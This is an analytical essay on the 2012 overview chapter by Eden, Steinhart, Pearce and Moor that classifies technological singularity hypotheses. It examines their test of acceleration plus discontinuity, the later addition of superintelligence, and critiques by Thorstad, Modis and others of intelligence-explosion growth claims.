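# The typology of singularity hypotheses in Eden, Steinhart, Pearce and Moor (2012)

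## Who wrote the 2012 overview, and what problem did it address?

A technological singularity is a predicted event or period in which technology radically changes human civilization, and perhaps human nature. Most people who expect one expect it this century, and most expect it to result from superintelligence, which is intelligence far beyond that of any human being, whether in a machine or in a human altered by technology. They have otherwise used the word in different ways, which Eden, Steinhart, Pearce and Moor (2012) tried to sort out in *Singularity Hypotheses: An Overview*. Their twelve-page paper gave a test for what counts as a singularity hypothesis and divided the hypotheses into two scenarios, one about machines and one about humans.

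Amnon Eden, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, wrote the chapter with the philosophers Eric Steinhart of William Paterson University, James Moor of Dartmouth College and David Pearce. It opens *Singularity Hypotheses: A Scientific and Philosophical Assessment*, which Eden, Steinhart and Moor edited with Johnny Søraker, a philosopher at the University of Twente. Pearce is a transhumanist, meaning that he wants to use technology to overcome human limits. He did not edit the book, but he contributed an essay defending one version of the human scenario, which is one of the positions the chapter classifies.

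Springer's page for *Singularity Hypotheses* has a copyright year of 2012, but the e-book came out on 3 April 2013 and the hardcover ten days later, so some writers, including Eden, date the chapter to 2013. Eden and colleagues had posted the chapter's opening on the project's blog in July 2012.

### Where the term came from

This use of the word "singularity" goes back to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann. In a memorial essay, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled that they had discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Ulam did not put the remark in quotation marks or date the conversation. Later writers made the remark more definite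 than Ulam's report of how things appeared to be going. Eden and colleagues present it as something von Neumann "is quoted as saying", and Eden had already described it as a forecast in a call for papers.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good called this runaway process an intelligence explosion. His argument depends only on somebody building the first such machine, not on any trend in technology.

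Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to the creation of superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. He thought it might come from computers that "wake up", from large networks together with their users, from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the human mind. He called the last three routes, which build on people, intelligence amplification, and thought them probably easier than pure artificial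 intelligence.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the idea. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he expected it around 2045. His definition does not require a superhuman mind, which Vinge had thought indispensable, though Kurzweil does expect such minds to exist.

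Eden and colleagues also look for precursors well before von Neumann. They cite Hegel, who in 1807 described human culture as progressing towards absolute knowing; Samuel Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* (1872) has machines evolving past their makers; and the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought the universe was evolving at an accelerating rate towards pure mind. Their twentieth-century examples include the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and Alvin and Heidi Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock* (1970). Their most striking case is the American writer Henry Adams, who in 1904 proposed measuring technological progress by the amount of coal a society consumes. In 1909 he drew history as a curve bending towards the vertical, with a formula for the length of each phase. On their account, he put the singularity at about 2025, which they call "remarkably close to modern singularitarians".

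Adams derived the 2025 date from a "law of squares" borrowed from electricity, not from the coal figures. In his 1909 essay, reprinted in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1920), he proposed that the average motion of each phase of thought is the square of the motion of the phase before, so each phase lasts the square root of its predecessor's duration. He gave the Mechanical Phase 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase of √300, or about seventeen and a half years, then runs to 1917, and an Ethereal Phase of √17.5, or about four years, brings Thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. That is his main answer. He reached 2025 only by supposing that the Mechanical Phase might last a hundred years longer, which makes the next two phases √400 = 20 years and √20 ≈ 4.5 years. Adams called the difference to the last term negligible, which is true of the last phase's length,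 but the end date moves by a century. His argument anticipates later ones in having ever shorter phases and a finite end date, but he agrees with Kurzweil's generation about the date only if we choose the second of his two figures.

### A debate without an agreed target

By 2009 the singularity had many critics, some of whom called it pseudo-science or mocked it as the "rapture of the nerds". In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) granted that many of their objections were valid arguments, but said it was unclear what the critics were objecting to.

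An objection to one account of the singularity can leave another intact. If a critic shows that computing power will soon stop growing, this weakens Kurzweil's extrapolations from trend curves and Vinge's dates, but not Good's inference. If a critic proves that no machine can think, Good's argument fails, but the view that biology will produce the first superhuman minds is unaffected. Eden and colleagues note that accounts differed on the singularity's causes, consequences and timescale, on whether it is an event or a period, and on whether it is the first of its kind. Some writers expected intelligent machines to emerge, while others expected posthumans, descendants of ours whose abilities technology has raised far beyond present human limits. Given so little agreement on basic questions, Eden and colleagues doubted "whether the notion of singularity is at all coherent".

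Eden first tried to clear this up with a conference track in Barcelona in July 2009, part of the seventh European Conference on Computing and Philosophy. His call for papers, *Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies*, drew heavily on Kurzweil. Two of its eight topics were the assessment and the history of the "Law of Accelerating Returns", Kurzweil's name for the claim that technological evolution speeds itself up. Eden's call for a second track, in Munich in October 2010, dropped the law and asked more neutrally for claims and evidence about acceleration. It also added topics on safe and unsafe artificial general intelligence and on the prospects of "transhuman breakthroughs". In 2009 he had described the explosive improvement of human beings as a process parallel to that of machines, but he now called it "parallel or alternative", a small change that anticipates the later division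 into two scenarios.

Some participants had practical hopes for the meetings. Shulman, who had presented at the Barcelona track, passed on the Munich call to readers of the forum LessWrong in *Singularity Call for Papers*. He wrote that good papers could help legitimate the field and so reduce existential risk, though poor ones might do the opposite. According to Eden, none of the participants argued that people should ignore the risks of AI, and the main conclusion was that a proper debate on the merits had yet to take place. Since nobody defended the opposing view on this central point, the meetings were not going to settle what the dispute was about.

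So the organizers looked for opponents. Late in 2010, Eden, Søraker, Moor and Steinhart published a call for essays, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, for a peer-reviewed volume. They asked whether believers had deluded themselves with visions "straight from Cloud Cuckooland" or whether sceptics suffered from "carbon chauvinism". They wanted essays of around 7,000 words that a scientifically literate non-specialist could follow. In *Motivation (David Chalmers)* (2010), on the project's blog, they followed the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that the case for a singularity is one "that we should take seriously". Steinhart's web page for the book still uses the call's singular title, but the published volume uses the plural, which fits the editors' finding that there was more than one hypothesis.

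In the call they said only that they might ask for commentaries on selected essays. In the end, 17 of the 19 essays got replies, 21 in all. Eden later wrote that a short rebuttal follows each essay, which is slightly exaggerated, since two have none. Vinge and Kurzweil contributed only replies to the book, Vinge to three of the sceptical chapters and Kurzweil to one.

### Fifteen questions

Eden and colleagues held that before scientists accept any version of the singularity hypothesis, someone must restate it as "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture", which says clearly what will happen and which evidence could in principle refute. To help do this, the project put fifteen questions to economists, computer scientists, biologists, mathematicians, philosophers and futurists. Eden (2010) had written the first five for the Munich conference, and they appear almost word for word in the final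 list.

Three of the fifteen questions concern the claim itself. The opening question includes "What exactly is being claimed?" Contributors also had to say whether a singularity is a sharp break, like a phase transition in physics, or a long process, like one of the Tofflers' "waves" of social change. They also had to say whether there can be several singularities, including narrow ones in chess or car driving.

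Four more questions are about acceleration. One is "What, if anything, can be said to be accelerating?" The others are whether Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, has the same standing as the laws of thermodynamics; whether machine intelligence has really been rising; and how to interpret the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores.

The largest group has six questions, about evidence and conditions. Contributors had to say whether and how anyone can refute or corroborate the conjecture, what in the history of technology or in economics points to a singularity by 2050, and which milestones would come first. They also had to state the necessary and sufficient conditions for an intelligence explosion, for machine intelligence on a par with ours, and for a working whole brain emulation. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes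 this last technology as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Many writers call the result an upload.

The remaining two questions are about what would follow. One is how different enhancement would make our descendants from us, and the other is what the effects would be on practically everything else, from ethics and warfare to religion.

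The chapter does not answer the question about refutation. Eden and colleagues offer a test for recognizing a singularity hypothesis, which is that it combines acceleration with discontinuity, but a hypothesis can pass that test without making any checkable predictions. Each contributor still had to try to restate his or her own version in falsifiable form.

### How the volume divides the field

The book's four parts cover two kinds of singularity. The four essays in Part I argue that a singularity of artificial superintelligence is likely. They include one by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the evidence for an intelligence explosion and one by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber on progress towards human-level AI. The five essays in Part II discuss the dangers of the same scenario, above all the question of what such machines would value. Among them are Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay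 on friendly AI and James Miller's on the economic incentives of a firm that could build a superintelligence.

Part III covers posthuman superintelligence in four essays. Pearce expects humans to rewrite their own genetic code and improve themselves without limit. The neuroscientist Randal Koene argues for whole brain emulation. The other two essays fit the heading less well. The biologist Dennis Bray doubts one of the main routes, warning that copying a brain may take far more than a model of its neurons and synapses. David Roden worries about the moral consequences of superintelligent beings "whether artificial or of biological origin", so his essay belongs to both scenarios.

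The six chapters of Part IV are sceptical about different things. A panel of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion or any loss of human control. Theodore Modis, a futurist, argues that technological growth follows S-shaped curves, which look exponential for a while and then level off, and Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti think the pace of change is already slowing. Diane Proudfoot treats belief in the singularity as a kind of religion, and so do Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello. In the last chapter, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepts that change accelerates, even on a cosmic scale, but sees no reason to think the next step will matter more than earlier ones.

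## What makes a claim a singularity hypothesis?

Because accounts of a technological singularity disagreed about so much, Eden and colleagues looked for what they had in common. In the section "Towards a Definition", they name two features, acceleration and discontinuity, which they find in every account and think occur together nowhere else. They therefore proceed on the premise that the two features are jointly necessary and sufficient "to take a manuscript to be concerned with" a singularity hypothesis. A text with both features qualifies, whatever its claims about machines, brains or dates. A text about steady progress towards a great upheaval does not qualify, nor does one about accelerating progress that never reaches a turning point.

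A text can be "concerned with" a singularity hypothesis without endorsing it. Modis's chapter discusses one that he thinks is false because technological growth levels off. If the two conditions applied to what an author believes, his chapter and other sceptical ones would fail, yet Eden and colleagues say that the essays in their book share the combination. So we have to apply the conditions to the hypothesis a text discusses, whether the author defends it or attacks it. Meeting them is no evidence that the hypothesis is true, but it shows what the text is about, which an editor needs to know when deciding whether an essay belongs in the book.

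### Acceleration of what?

Eden and colleagues define acceleration as "a rate of growth in some quantity". Taken literally, this is too weak, since a savings account has a rate of growth. Their examples all involve growth that gets faster, which can happen in two ways. Toffler, in *Future Shock*, estimated that the total output of the advanced economies was doubling about every fifteen years. An economy that keeps doubling at that pace adds more each year than it did the year before, but its percentage growth rate stays at about 4.7 per cent. Toffler added that the doubling times were shrinking, which means that the percentage rate was rising too.

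A quantity can grow to infinity by a finite date only if its percentage growth rate rises. Suppose that one doubling takes fifteen years and each later doubling takes nine-tenths as long as the one before. Then infinitely many doublings fit into 15/(1 − 0.9) = 150 years. This is hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it never reaches infinity, and no point on its curve is special. Showing that computing power grows exponentially therefore establishes a kind of acceleration, but by itself gives no reason to expect a discontinuity.

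Writers on the singularity have measured different things. Kurzweil uses the number of computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. The economist Robin Hanson uses rates of economic growth. Others use milestones instead of a continuous quantity. The astronomer Carl Sagan, for example, listed cells with nuclei, vertebrates, mammals, primates and finally *Homo sapiens*, which appeared at ever shorter intervals. Several contributors to the volume point to the increasingly hard problems that machine learning has solved. Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, uses energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system per second per gram of its mass.

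These quantities need not rise together. Chaisson calculates that ENIAC, a room-sized computer of the 1940s, had an energy rate density of 64,000 ergs per second per gram, compared with 320,000 for the Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s, and 280,000 for a MacBook laptop. Energy rate density therefore fell slightly between the Cray-1 and the MacBook, although the number of transistors on a chip was doubling roughly every eighteen months and computing was becoming much cheaper. Chaisson suggests that the growth of energy rate density parallels Moore's law and may even be the reason for it, but his figures for these two machines don't fit that suggestion.

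Milestones are also hard to count because, as Toffler wrote, there is "no absolute way to measure change". Anyone who counts the events in a period must first decide what to count as an event. Adams, Kurzweil and Chaisson each try to get round such problems by proposing a single law behind many kinds of acceleration. The test does not require such a law, only that some quantity accelerates, so two authors can both pass even if the quantity one of them cares about is rising rapidly while the other's is flat.

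### Turning points and horizons

The second condition, discontinuity, is mainly a claim about history. A singularity marks a turning point, which Eden and colleagues say can take anywhere from a few hours to years. A turning point of a few hours would be a "hard takeoff", in which an artificial intelligence far surpasses the human level almost at once. They cite Toffler as an example of the longer period. Eden later extended the range to decades. A change that takes decades is abrupt only in comparison with what came before it, and is not a discontinuity in the mathematical sense of a jump in a curve. Fifty years, for example, is short compared with the ten thousand years in which most people lived by farming.

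Eden and colleagues think that the word "singularity" comes less from mathematics than from black holes, and they use two parts of a black hole to explain it. The first is the centre, where, in theory, density and the curvature of spacetime become infinite, "or rather meaningless". They compare this with IQ, which places a person relative to other people and so could not sensibly score a mind far beyond every human being.

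A black hole also has an event horizon, the boundary around its centre. An outside observer cannot see past it, and nothing that crosses it can come back. Kurzweil, Pearce and others see a similar boundary in human affairs. If people cannot understand superintelligent minds, they cannot predict or understand what will happen once such minds are in charge.

A turning point and a limit on prediction can each occur without the other, though the metaphor makes them look like one thing. If astronomers had worked out the path of a large comet heading for Earth, its arrival would be a turning point whose effects they had foreseen. Next year's share prices are hard to predict but may not change the course of history. *What is the Singularity?*, from the futurist group Transpolitica, accordingly lists a radical break in human history and practically unforeseeable outcomes as separate elements of its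 definition. Eden and colleagues never say outright whether a singularity hypothesis needs both, and whether two of the cases below qualify depends on the answer.

Both parts of the metaphor also depend on superintelligence. IQ stops being a useful measure because some minds are too far above ours to score, and the horizon exists because we could not follow their thinking. So Eden and colleagues use superintelligence to explain discontinuity, although they leave it out of the test.

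### The Argument from Acceleration

Acceleration also has a quite different role in the chapter, as a reason for believing in a singularity. Advocates such as Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolate curves of past progress, and Eden and colleagues set out their reasoning, which they call the Argument from Acceleration, in four steps:

1. Technological progress has been accelerating for a long time.
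2. There are good reasons to think it will go on accelerating for at least several more decades.
3. If it does, our technology will become so powerful that it radically transforms our bodies, minds, societies and economies.
4. Therefore this transformation is likely.

The first step matters only as evidence for the second. The second and third together support the conclusion, but it can be unlikely even if each step is likely. Someone who gives the second step a 70 per cent chance, and the third a 70 per cent chance if the second holds, gets only a 49 per cent chance of the transformation by this route, though other routes could make it more likely.

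Most critics who engage with the premises deny the second step. Some expect growth to level off, while others expect it to end in collapse, as in the computer models behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report on population, resources and pollution. Those who mock the singularity attack the third step, which they regard as an old apocalyptic fantasy restated in technical terms.

None of this affects the test. If the critics of the second step are right, the argument fails and Kurzweil's hypothesis loses support, but it is still a singularity hypothesis. The argument's premises are that progress has already been speeding up and will continue to do so, whereas a hypothesis can pass the test even if all the acceleration is in the future. The argument's conclusion is a radical transformation that might or might not involve a superhuman mind.

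### Self-improving machines

Good's intelligence explosion shows why the test for a singularity hypothesis should be kept separate from the argument for one. Good does not argue from a trend, yet his hypothesis clearly includes a turning point, an invention after which people would never need to invent anything again. The acceleration comes from machines improving one another, and Eden and colleagues are more definite about it than Good is. In their account of his process, each generation of machines takes less time to appear than the one before. Good argues only that a machine better than us at everything would be better at designing machines. The next design may also be harder, so it would not necessarily take less time. But the word "explosion" implies acceleration, so it is fair to count his hypothesis as passing the test.

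In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, their essay for the volume, Muehlhauser and Salamon argue for an intelligence explosion without relying on a trend. They say they will not assume that Moore's law continues, that technological trends are exponential, or that progress in AI will accelerate rather than slow down, though they do not deny these things. They argue that several routes lead to human-level AI, including the emulation of a human brain, so the case for an explosion should not depend on any one trend. Once people have built an AI that is better than they are at designing AI, it has a reason to improve itself, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Each improvement then raises "the intelligence that does the improving".

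They also explain why the change might come suddenly. As long as machines can do only part of the work of designing AI, the part left to humans limits the overall speed. Progress from 98 to 99 per cent of the tasks therefore makes far more difference than progress from 50 to 51 per cent. If machines do their share almost instantly while people work at their usual speed, the work goes twice as fast when machines do 50 per cent of it, and only slightly faster than that at 51 per cent. At 98 per cent it goes fifty times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. At 100 per cent, people no longer slow it down. On these assumptions, even a slow, steady advance in what machines can do would sharply speed up research as they approached doing all of the work.

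Acceleration has to count even if it begins only at this stage. The test sets no date by which acceleration must begin, and Eden and colleagues mention "a recursive process of self-modification" when they discuss it. Their definition would also be a poor one if it excluded Good's process, which is one of their two main scenarios. The condition therefore covers two very different claims, one about a trend we can already measure and one about what machines will do if somebody builds them. Evidence about past economic growth or computer prices bears directly on the first claim, but it bears on the second only insofar as it helps us judge whether anybody will build the machines.

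Self-improvement does not guarantee acceleration, either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, uses "recursive self-improvement" to cover cases where intelligence explodes, where progress merely becomes some multiple faster, and where the gains soon fizzle out. The outcome depends on whether improved systems speed up discovery enough to outpace its growing difficulty. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the evidence suggests that they could if AI takes over AI research. The test, however, concerns only what a hypothesis predicts. Muehlhauser and Salamon's hypothesis passes because they predict a "rapid cascade of self-improvement cycles". A hypothesis that machines will improve themselves at a constant rate and overtake us after several centuries would fail.

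### Toffler and Chaisson

*Future Shock* (1970) is about the stress and disorientation people suffer when their society changes too fast for them. Toffler describes both acceleration and a break with the past. Besides the shrinking doubling times, he reports that roughly half of all the energy people had used in the past two thousand years was used in the last hundred. To show the break, he divides the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of sixty-two years each, 650 of them spent in caves. Only in the last two did anyone use an electric motor, and most of the goods in daily use date from the 800th. During that lifetime the United States became the first major country in which manual workers were a minority of the labour force outside farming. Toffler thought this was the beginning of a third stage of economic life, after agriculture and industry.

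Eden and colleagues say that the Tofflers observed "both acceleration and discontinuity", so by their own test *Future Shock* concerns a singularity hypothesis. To show how large a break the book describes, they quote a sentence about "the second great divide in human history", but they omit the middle, so the second divide appears to be "the shift from barbarism to civilization". In Toffler's text, that shift is the first divide, and the second is the change happening around him. He also attributes the comparison to "a growing body of reputable opinion", though he plainly agrees with it.

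Toffler's case helps settle what discontinuity means. He asks readers to put a silent "probably" before every "will" because forecasting is always difficult, not because he thinks minds beyond our understanding will make the future unpredictable. If his claim counts as a singularity hypothesis, a historical turning point must be enough for discontinuity, without an event horizon.

Toffler's hypothesis also suggests that the test is too broad. His argument is about an economy that may change faster than people can adapt, and it does not rest on superintelligence. Yet Eden and colleagues open their chapter by saying that singularity hypotheses refer to one of two scenarios, both about superintelligence. Toffler's hypothesis therefore passes their test without fitting either scenario. They could reply that he is a forerunner, and they do discuss him in their historical survey. But if passing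 the test is sufficient, his hypothesis still counts as a singularity hypothesis, and so do many accounts of how modern life has sped up and left the old world behind.

Chaisson's view poses a different problem. He holds that energy rate density has been rising for some fourteen billion years, slowly in stars and galaxies, faster in living things and fastest in human culture. About two ergs per second pass through each gram of the Sun, compared with some 20,000 for a human body and 500,000 for society as a whole. He writes that a technological singularity, "viewed as an evolutionary milestone, is indeed near", but he ranks it with many earlier milestones, including the origin of life, the first many-celled organisms and the birth of language.

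Chaisson's chapter is clearly about a singularity hypothesis, but it is less clear whether his own view is one. Eden and colleagues say it is not, because he accepts acceleration and rejects discontinuity. But he rejects only the claim that this discontinuity is special. A turning point can be one of a series, and Toffler's is explicitly the second. The condition requires a turning point in human history, not in the history of the universe, and Eden and colleagues report that on Chaisson's view the singularity may well arrive "with profound consequences for the human race". By the standard under which Toffler's view qualifies, Chaisson's should too.

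### Superintelligence as a third condition

In 2016 Eden changed the definition. He wrote that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, which may belong to machines or to enhanced humans. He explains in a footnote that the earlier definition left out superintelligence because he and his co-authors took it as implied, since they had presented a singularity as the emergence of artificial or posthuman superintelligence.

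The two scenarios at the start of the chapter and the black-hole metaphor all involve superintelligence, which gives some support to the view that it was implied all along. But if it was, Toffler was an odd choice of example, and Eden and colleagues had used him to illustrate both acceleration and discontinuity. If those two conditions need an unstated third, they are not sufficient, so the revision is better understood as a correction than as a clarification.

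The third condition makes no difference to Good or to Muehlhauser and Salamon, whose hypotheses are already about superintelligent machines. The most obvious improvement is that it excludes *Future Shock*. Eden still cites Toffler for examples of acceleration and of a long discontinuity, but this is now harmless because a writer can illustrate two of the conditions without meeting all three.

Whether the 2016 test changes the verdict on Chaisson depends on whose reading we accept. According to Eden, Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, so he fails both the 2012 and 2016 tests for the same reason. Eden finds superintelligence in Chaisson's phrase about "the next evolutionary leap forward beyond sentient beings". But Chaisson is talking about complexity there, and he warns that energy rate density measures complexity, "not necessarily of intelligence".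 A laptop scores nearly twice as high as a human brain, and riding a bicycle four times as high as playing the violin, so it would be a strange measure of intelligence. He thinks some machines are already more complex than their makers, but denies that this makes them smarter. He leaves open whether people will merge with machines, succumb to them or live alongside them. So if Chaisson's position passes the 2012 test, as it seems to, it fails the 2016 test because it lacks superintelligence, and his verdict changes along with Toffler's.

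The narrower definition excludes von Neumann's remark to Ulam, which describes acceleration and a turning point but, as Vinge noticed, no superhuman minds. The remark therefore meets only two of Eden's three conditions, yet he calls it the "canonical definition" of a singularity and quotes it to explain discontinuity. He could correctly answer that a remark in conversation is not a careful account and that this one gives no date, but a definition that excludes Toffler for leaving out superintelligence has to exclude von Neumann for the same reason.

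## Who has used the classification, and what do critics dispute?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, used the overview's test, which combines acceleration with discontinuity. The economists Satoshi Nakano and Kazuhiko Nishimura used the overview's division into a machine scenario and a human one.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, follows Eden and colleagues in giving a singularity hypothesis three components: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that the accelerated growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The 2012 test already implies the first component, since it defines acceleration as growth in some quantity, but listing it separately means each author must say what will grow. The third component goes slightly further than the test, which requires a hypothesis to include both acceleration and discontinuity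 but doesn't require the acceleration to cause the discontinuity.

Nakano and Nishimura (2025), in *The role of substitution elasticity in Domar aggregation*, make much lighter use of the chapter. They model how productivity gains spread through industries that buy one another's products. If producers can easily replace one input with another, a finite rise in productivity can drive the price of a good towards zero as a matrix in the model becomes singular, meaning it has no inverse. In their concluding remarks, they mention the two scenarios from Eden and colleagues only to distinguish their own singularity from them. Nakano and Nishimura also write that neither scenario goes beyond exponential growth, which overlooks the hyperbolic models of an intelligence explosion.

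Some works cite the book without using its classification. Thorstad also lists it among several essay collections to show how much attention the singularity hypothesis has attracted, and Modis (2024) cites it in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* because it contains one of his papers. One philosopher has used the chapter's classification as a template and two economists have used it as a contrast, so it is far from being the standard classification.

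### Thorstad's version of the hypothesis

Thorstad applies the general form to the best-known singularity hypothesis. The quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents, and the discontinuity is a world in which machines far more intelligent than humans control what happens to us. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the hypothesized growth in intelligence.

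Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms but not in percentage terms, and Thorstad thinks it is often too slow for an explosion. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth. In one model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

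This growth also has to last. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who defend the hypothesis in the 2012 volume, have in mind a machine at least a hundred to a thousand times as intelligent as a human. Thorstad warns against assuming that a rapid trend will continue that long. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous 1960 model it reached infinity by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

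Thorstad's version is stricter than the 2012 test. The test sets no minimum growth rate, and Eden and colleagues allow the turning point to take years, so even the twenty-year rise could pass. A hypothesis on which machines merely transform the economy might pass too, although Thorstad sets such claims aside as weaker and deserving separate consideration. His version also leaves out the human scenario.

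### Five objections to rapid growth

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubting the growth claim. One is that the claim is extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence, not just a demonstration that such growth is physically possible. Another is that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by spending far more on research, whose productivity fell eighteenfold.

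He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Money and physical limits are further obstacles, since new factories cost billions, chips need energy and cooling, and the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times as intelligent between 1972 and 2022, although the number of transistors in the best chips rose by that factor.

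Thorstad's argument against an explosion uses the same arithmetic of bottlenecks as Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument for one. Muehlhauser and Salamon expect the part of AI research that machines cannot do to shrink to nothing, which would remove the limit. Thorstad expects something to remain, such as mining materials or building factories. Who is right depends on how far an AI can improve its software while the factories catch up, which we cannot work out from the arithmetic.

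Thorstad then asks whether the leading philosophical defences overcome these doubts. Chalmers relies on the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he cites Alan Turing, whose design ability exceeded the average person's by a relatively small amount but led to the computer. Thorstad answers that one case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, cannot show that returns will stay high. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but much worse at designing machines.

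In a more elaborate argument, Bostrom takes the speed at which intelligence grows to be the effort that goes into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. If intelligence, I, has been doubling every eighteen months under constant effort, its growth is exponential. The speed is therefore proportional to I, and recalcitrance must have been falling as 1/I. If the AI then does the work, so that effort rises in proportion to I, the speed becomes proportional to I divided by 1/I, or I², and growth is hyperbolic.

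Thorstad rejects both suppositions. He argues that intelligence has not kept pace with hardware, and he cites the eighteenfold rise in effort per doubling as evidence that effort has not stayed constant. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because recalcitrance is effort per unit, not per doubling. At one doubling every two years, the last doubling before 2014 added about a million times as many transistors as the first one after 1971, so the effort per transistor fell steeply. If intelligence did grow in step with transistor counts, Bostrom's model would still give hyperbolic growth. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on the claim that intelligence has not kept pace with hardware.

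### S-curves and slowdowns

Two of the sceptical chapters in the 2012 volume also deny that acceleration will continue. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, on which the speed of growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that remains. The curve resembles an exponential at first, but by the time it reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, the exponential is 15 per cent higher, which Modis considers a clear difference. The curve can then grow only about another sevenfold. He estimates that American oil production, the number of transistors on a chip and world population each began to matter to society at between 7 and 13 per cent of their ceilings. A trend that has just begun to matter can therefore grow at most another fourteenfold, which he thinks is too little for a singularity.

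The weak step is Modis's rule that a process below about 10 per cent of its final size cannot seriously affect society. He supports it by comparing such a process to a tree seedling, which animals can easily eat or trample. But in the same chapter he takes seriously an estimate that the Earth could support a trillion people, and says that if it is right, the population will eventually reach that number. The seven billion people alive in 2012 were less than 1 per cent of a trillion, so by his rule they could not have seriously affected society.

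Kurzweil replied that he had made the same point about S-curves. Any one technology levels off, he wrote, but another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so the computing power that a dollar buys keeps growing exponentially. He dismissed Modis's data on car accidents, AIDS and GDP as irrelevant to information technology, and estimated from the physics of computation that a trillions-fold improvement was still to come. Modis had anticipated the point about successive technologies, and answered that a series of S-curves forms a larger one, which also levels off. Kurzweil accepts that there are ultimate limits, so the two disagree about how high those limits are. Vinge, in his reply, asked how much computing power and software superhuman intelligence needs, and whether progress will get that far. An S-curve that levels off above that point would not prevent a singularity.

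Modis also collected lists of the most important events since the Big Bang, merged them into 28 milestones, and assumed that the change each one brought was inversely proportional to the time until the next. An exponential curve fitted to these data puts the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. His S-curve puts the next one in 2033 and the one after in 2078. In his 2024 paper, Modis reported that none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential had appeared, and took this as support for the S-curve.

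The failure counts against that particular exponential, which would have reached infinite change within about a year of the last date. But that exponential was never Kurzweil's forecast, which is for around 2045. The result also depends on Modis's judgement of what counts as a milestone. He suggests that advances in AI, robotics and other fields could together make up the 2033 milestone. If the AI of the mid-2020s already qualifies, it came too late for the exponential and too early for the S-curve. Modis had conceded in 2012 that important events may seem to crowd together only because people remember recent ones better, in which case neither curve is very informative.

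Plebe and Perconti (2012), in *The Slowdown Hypothesis*, think that human-like machines are possible but that research towards them tends to slow down. They treat the remaining distance as a sum with one term for each mental process that researchers are studying. A term shrinks as machines get better at that process, but studying one process tends to reveal others, which add new terms. Research on artificial vision, for example, branched into work on motion, colour, shape, attention and faces. If most fields give rise to a new one every five or eight years, the sum grows over a century. If later discoveries matter less and branching becomes rarer, it stays roughly level.

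However, Plebe and Perconti admit that their sum covers only the known processes, so discovering a new one makes the distance look greater even if machines are improving as fast as before. They also wrote that no artificial system could design new algorithms, the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion. This was no longer true by 2022, when, as Forethought notes, researchers used AI to design a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices.

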